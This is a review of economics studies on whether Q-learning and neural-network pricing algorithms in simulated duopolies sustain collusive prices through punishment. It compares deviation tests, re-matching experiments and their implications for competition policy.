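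The amount of exploration in the 2023 simulations makes slow learning a serious possibility. Calvano and colleagues report a single value of β, the rate at which experimentation declines, which is 100 times the value in the main 2020 experiment. If they also used it for the algorithms with memory, those algorithms would have visited each entry in the Q-table through random choice about 0.2 times on average, compared with about 20 times in 2020. Algorithms without memory have only 15 entries and would have explored each one thoroughly. This thorough exploration may explain their competitive prices as much as their inability to punish does.

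## Do the learned responses make undercutting unprofitable?

After undercutting its rival, a firm can return to its usual strategy or choose each later price based on how the rival responds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated what the best plan of the second kind would earn against a trained algorithm. They found that it is usually profitable, even though a one-period cut usually is not.

In the standard market, 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms trained for two million periods each, with regular restarts, and five more pairs trained without restarts under the original stopping rule. The price index, which is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price, averaged 0.67 across the 1,024 pairs. All the later tests used frozen policies.

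### A losing price cut and a profitable plan

The forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs, or 92 per cent. On average, the firm that cut its price gained 0.035 in that period and lost 0.208, after discounting, in the periods that followed. In the other 78 pairs, the rival also responded, but too mildly to cancel the gain. These results agree with the original study.

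In that test, the firm returns to its own trained rule after the cut, whether or not that rule is the best response to the price war. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso removed this restriction. A frozen rival's next price depends only on the last two prices, so a firm that knows the rival's rule faces a planning problem with 225 states. Dynamic programming solves such a problem exactly by valuing each choice according to its immediate profit and the state it leads to. On average, the best plan earned 17.5 per cent more than the firm's trained rule. Only 124 of the 2,048 algorithms were already playing a best response, and both algorithms were doing so in only one pair. In the five pairs trained to the original stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4 per cent.

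In an invented example, a price cut that loses money if the firm then returns to its own rule is profitable if the firm follows a different plan. Both firms charge 1.78 and earn 0.323 per period. One cuts to 1.62 and earns 0.355, and the rival responds by charging 1.54 in the next period. Under its own rule, the firm would charge about 1.56 in that period, and both prices would then climb back slowly. But the firm could do better if the rival's rule were to charge 1.89 after a period in which the firm charged 1.70 and the rival 1.54, and to stay at 1.89 as long as the firm then charged 1.66. A firm that knew this would charge 1.70 while the rival charged 1.54, earning 0.219 that period, and then charge 1.66 and earn 0.399 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.95, this plan is worth 7.76, which is 20 per cent more than the 6.46 from staying at 1.78. The one-period test would not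 detect the plan, because the firm's own rule never sets a price of 1.70 at that point.

Gains this large suggest that the best plans involve more than undercutting. If the rival stayed at 1.78 forever, a firm that charged 1.62 in every period would earn only 10 per cent more than before. To gain 17.5 per cent, it would have to get the rival to charge more than 1.78. The calculation therefore shows that most trained pairs are some way from equilibrium, but it does not show that ordinary undercutting is profitable.

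These figures are hard to reconcile with the original equilibrium checks, in which about half the sessions were in equilibrium and the average algorithm gave up only 0.2 per cent of its profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the 0.2 per cent measures only what a firm would gain by changing its price once and then returning to its own rule. If so, both results can be true, because a plan's total gain is the discounted sum of the improvements it makes at each step. At a discount factor of 0.95, an improvement worth 0.9 per cent of the firm's discounted profit in every period after the first adds up to about 17.5 per cent. Calvano and colleagues found an average loss of 1.8 per cent across all 225 states, twice the improvement needed in each period.

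However, the 2020 paper describes its benchmark as the best response to the rival's strategy, and concludes that even a very clever opponent could hardly exploit the algorithms. If that description is right, the two studies contradict each other. The calculation method favours the narrower reading, because Calvano and colleagues obtained their values by solving a system of linear equations, which gives the value of a fixed rule. Finding the best plan means picking the highest value in every state, which is not a linear problem. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published their Q-tables, so other researchers could settle the matter by running both calculations on the same pairs.

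The algorithms miss the profitable plans because, as experimentation fades, they visit only a few states and stop correcting their estimates for the rest. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare this outcome to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player is right about what normally happens but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. Chica and colleagues make the same comparison for algorithms that never try undercutting.

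Another piece of evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso refined the grid from 15 to 200 prices without extending training beyond two million periods, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. They argue that the algorithms had to spread the same experimentation over more states. But a Q-table for 100 prices has a million entries, so two million periods allow about two visits to each on average. On the finest grids, nearly every pair of algorithms ended at about 1.58, the price their initial estimates already favoured, so they had probably learned very little. Calvano and colleagues, who did not limit training in this way, still found a profit gain of 70 per cent with 100 prices.

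### Why prices return

Prices return after a forced cut in nearly every pair of algorithms, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that this does not require a punishment strategy. Once both policies are frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. There are only 225 possible price pairs, so prices must eventually settle or repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of algorithms, every starting price pair led to the same final prices or the same cycle. Such a pair of algorithms returns to its usual prices after any disturbance, which is why prices also recover after a forced increase.

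A fixed map could also have several end points, so the researchers ran the same test on 1,024 pairs of random Q-tables. These pairs had 3.4 end points on average, compared with 1.1 for the trained pairs. The random pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70.4 per cent of trials, taking about 14 periods, while the trained pairs returned in 99.2 per cent, taking about five. Much of the tendency to return therefore comes from having two fixed rules and few states, and training makes the return faster and more reliable.

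However, real punishment can also return prices to a single end point. In the two-price market, two firms playing win-stay-lose-shift return to the high price from all four states, and at the standard discount factor they are in equilibrium. Price recovery alone therefore cannot show whether firms are punishing deviations or merely drifting back to the high price. The profit a firm loses during the recovery is more informative.

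Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also looked for a recognisable punishment rule in the Q-tables. They wrote two such rules by hand, one that punished a rival for as long as it undercut and one that punished it forever, and both fitted into a table of the standard size. The learned tables looked far more irregular. Each algorithm's replies to its rival's price were only weakly correlated with the most profitable single-period replies (the average rank correlation was 0.18). But a firm that is punishing its rival need not choose the most profitable reply for that period, so we can infer little about deterrence from this correlation.

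### What happens with a new partner?

If an algorithm had learned a general strategy for keeping prices high, that strategy should work with other algorithms trained in the same way. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched their frozen algorithms in 2,000 random pairings. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4 per cent of the new pairs priced below Nash. The index was no better, at 0.138, when both partners came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

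Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had already found such a collapse on a grid of 20 prices. Their algorithms earned between 70 and 87 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion when playing with their training partners. With new partners and learning switched off, they earned roughly the Nash profit on average, however long they played. Two pairs that had settled on the same high price could respond very differently to the same price cut, so algorithms taken from different pairs did not sustain that price together. When the new partner also had different costs from the old one, the profit measure fell by 72 per cent on average.

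When Calvano and colleagues re-matched the algorithms, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. The algorithms no longer experimented but kept learning, and they settled again in less than a tenth of the time their original training had taken. Their profits ended slightly below the old level, and returned to it if experimentation resumed. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that continued learning restored much of the lost profit.

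The collapse shows that the coordination is specific to the pair, but it is poor evidence that the pair lacked a punishment scheme. Suppose one firm punishes any departure from 1.78 and its new partner, trained separately, punishes any departure from 1.85. Each treats the other's normal price as a departure, so a price war follows even though both firms have real punishment schemes.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each frozen algorithm with a scripted grim-trigger opponent that started at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the algorithms had undercut the opponent and set off its permanent punishment. This shows that they had no general ability to recognise a threat. But a frozen algorithm cannot learn about a new opponent, and it may have been moving toward the price it charged with its old partner. The test also concerns how an algorithm responds to punishment,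 while deterrence in the original pair depends on how each algorithm punishes its partner.

In a market with four prices, *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) classes a policy as colluding if its profit ranks in the top third with its training partner and in the bottom third against an opponent that plays a best response. Because the definition includes vulnerability to a best response, the classification cannot show how common that vulnerability is among high-priced pairs.

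The re-matching results suggest that competition authorities could disrupt collusion by breaking up established pairs of algorithms, for instance through the entry of new firms or by making firms retrain their software. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit this claim to frozen policies, since algorithms that keep learning can coordinate again within tens of thousands of periods. A disruption could still keep prices low for a long time if firms change prices hourly, because 30,000 periods would then last more than three years. With price changes every minute, they would last about three weeks.

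Calvano and colleagues suggested that authorities could demand firms' pricing algorithms and test them in a simulation of the industry. Given these results, an authority would need to test rival firms' programs together, because a program that charges high prices with its usual rival might charge nearly competitive prices with an unfamiliar one.

Eschenbaum and colleagues are more worried about firms coordinating the design of their algorithms. When they let each algorithm remember only its own last price, high profits survived re-matching almost unchanged, at least in the markets where training had produced them. They call this robust collusion. Yet a frozen algorithm that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a price cut, so this is not collusion under Harrington's definition, and a ban on reward–punishment schemes would not cover it.

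### Evidence that price cuts are deterred

*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) provides better evidence for deterrence. Two Q-learning algorithms sell identical goods, so the cheaper firm gets every customer. Demand is randomly high or low in each period, and both algorithms observe it before setting prices. With a discount factor of 0.96, 48 per cent of sessions ended with both firms charging the same constant price whatever the demand. They earned about 81 per cent of the monopoly profit.

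The immediate gain from undercutting is far larger here than in the standard simulation. From a shared price of 2.5, a cut to 2.0 raises a firm's profit for that period by 83 per cent when demand is low and 71 per cent when it is high, compared with about 10 per cent for a cut from 1.78 in the standard simulation. Ye forced every possible one-period cut in both demand states and ran each test 1,000 times, because later demand was random. In the constant-price sessions, every cut left the firm worse off on average. After the smallest cut, the firm earned 81 per cent of its usual profit over the price war when demand started low, and 91 per cent when it started high.

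Although price cuts lost money on average, some pairs failed to deter some cuts. The smallest cut was profitable in 17 per cent of cases when demand was low and 31 per cent when it was high. The 29 per cent of sessions in which prices rose with demand failed the deviation test. The most common pattern at a discount factor of 0.76, in which firms charged less when demand was high, also failed. Ye suggests that these firms could not punish each other effectively because their normal cycle already included very low prices, so a price war led straight back to that cycle. They still earned more than the competitive profit.

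Frick tested neural-network algorithms in the standard market. They use soft actor-critic, a more modern method, and maximise average rather than discounted profit. In 100 runs of 50,000 periods, the mean profit gain was about 30 per cent. Frick reports that 36 per cent of simulations reached mutual best responses, but the test counted each firm's deviation separately, so this figure is the share of one-period price cuts that lost money. A run is in equilibrium only if both firms' cuts lose money, so at most 36 per cent of runs were in equilibrium.

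Some of those losses may not reflect punishment. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to Nash, 41 per cent of the cuts already lost money. A cut from a nearly competitive price gains almost nothing, so a slight reaction is enough to make it unprofitable. Frick does find a punishment pattern in the runs that passed the test by the end of training, where prices were low for one period and then gradually recovered. In one representative run, prices recovered after a small departure but settled near the Nash price after a large one. Most trained Q-learning pairs, by contrast, return to their usual prices from every state.

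Frick adds that even the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a per cent. This is weaker evidence against the profitability of undercutting than it seems, because the test averages a one-period gain over 100 periods. If both firms charge about 1.56, which corresponds to a profit gain of 30 per cent, the most profitable cut raises a firm's profit by about 1 per cent for one period. Averaged over 100 periods, that is 0.01 per cent, even if the rival never responds. A firm that kept undercutting such a rival could gain the full 1 per cent every period.

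### Which deviations did each study test?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from testing different deviations.

| Study | Algorithm | Deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning | Every one-period cut on the grid | More than 95 per cent lost money |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Q-learning | Most profitable one-period cut | Lost money in 92 per cent of pairs |
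| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Q-learning | Best plan of any length | Gained 17.5 per cent on average |
| Ye | Q-learning with visible demand changes | Every one-period cut | All lost money on average in constant-price sessions |
| Frick | Soft actor-critic | Most profitable one-period cut | 36 per cent lost money |
| Frick | Soft actor-critic | The same cut, held for five periods | 83 per cent of the cuts that had lost money still did |

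Across the Q-learning studies, a single price cut usually loses money when the firm then returns to its trained rule. Frick tests a five-period cut but fixes the firm's price in advance, whereas the best plan would adjust to the rival's response in each period. Calvano and colleagues also forced a five-period cut and saw a similar price war, but a similar price path does not establish that the longer cut loses money.

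To earn the 17.5 per cent gain, a firm would need to know its rival's price in every relevant state, and the rival would have to keep the same rule while the firm exploited it. A rival that was still learning might change its rule before the plan paid off. The smaller gain in the five pairs trained to the original stopping rule suggests that better training removes some of the opportunities, but five pairs are too few to show how many would remain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also restrict their conclusions to Q-learning with one demand function and one discount factor. Frick's algorithms can choose any price in a range, so a comparable test would have to approximate the best plan instead of calculating it exactly over 225 states.
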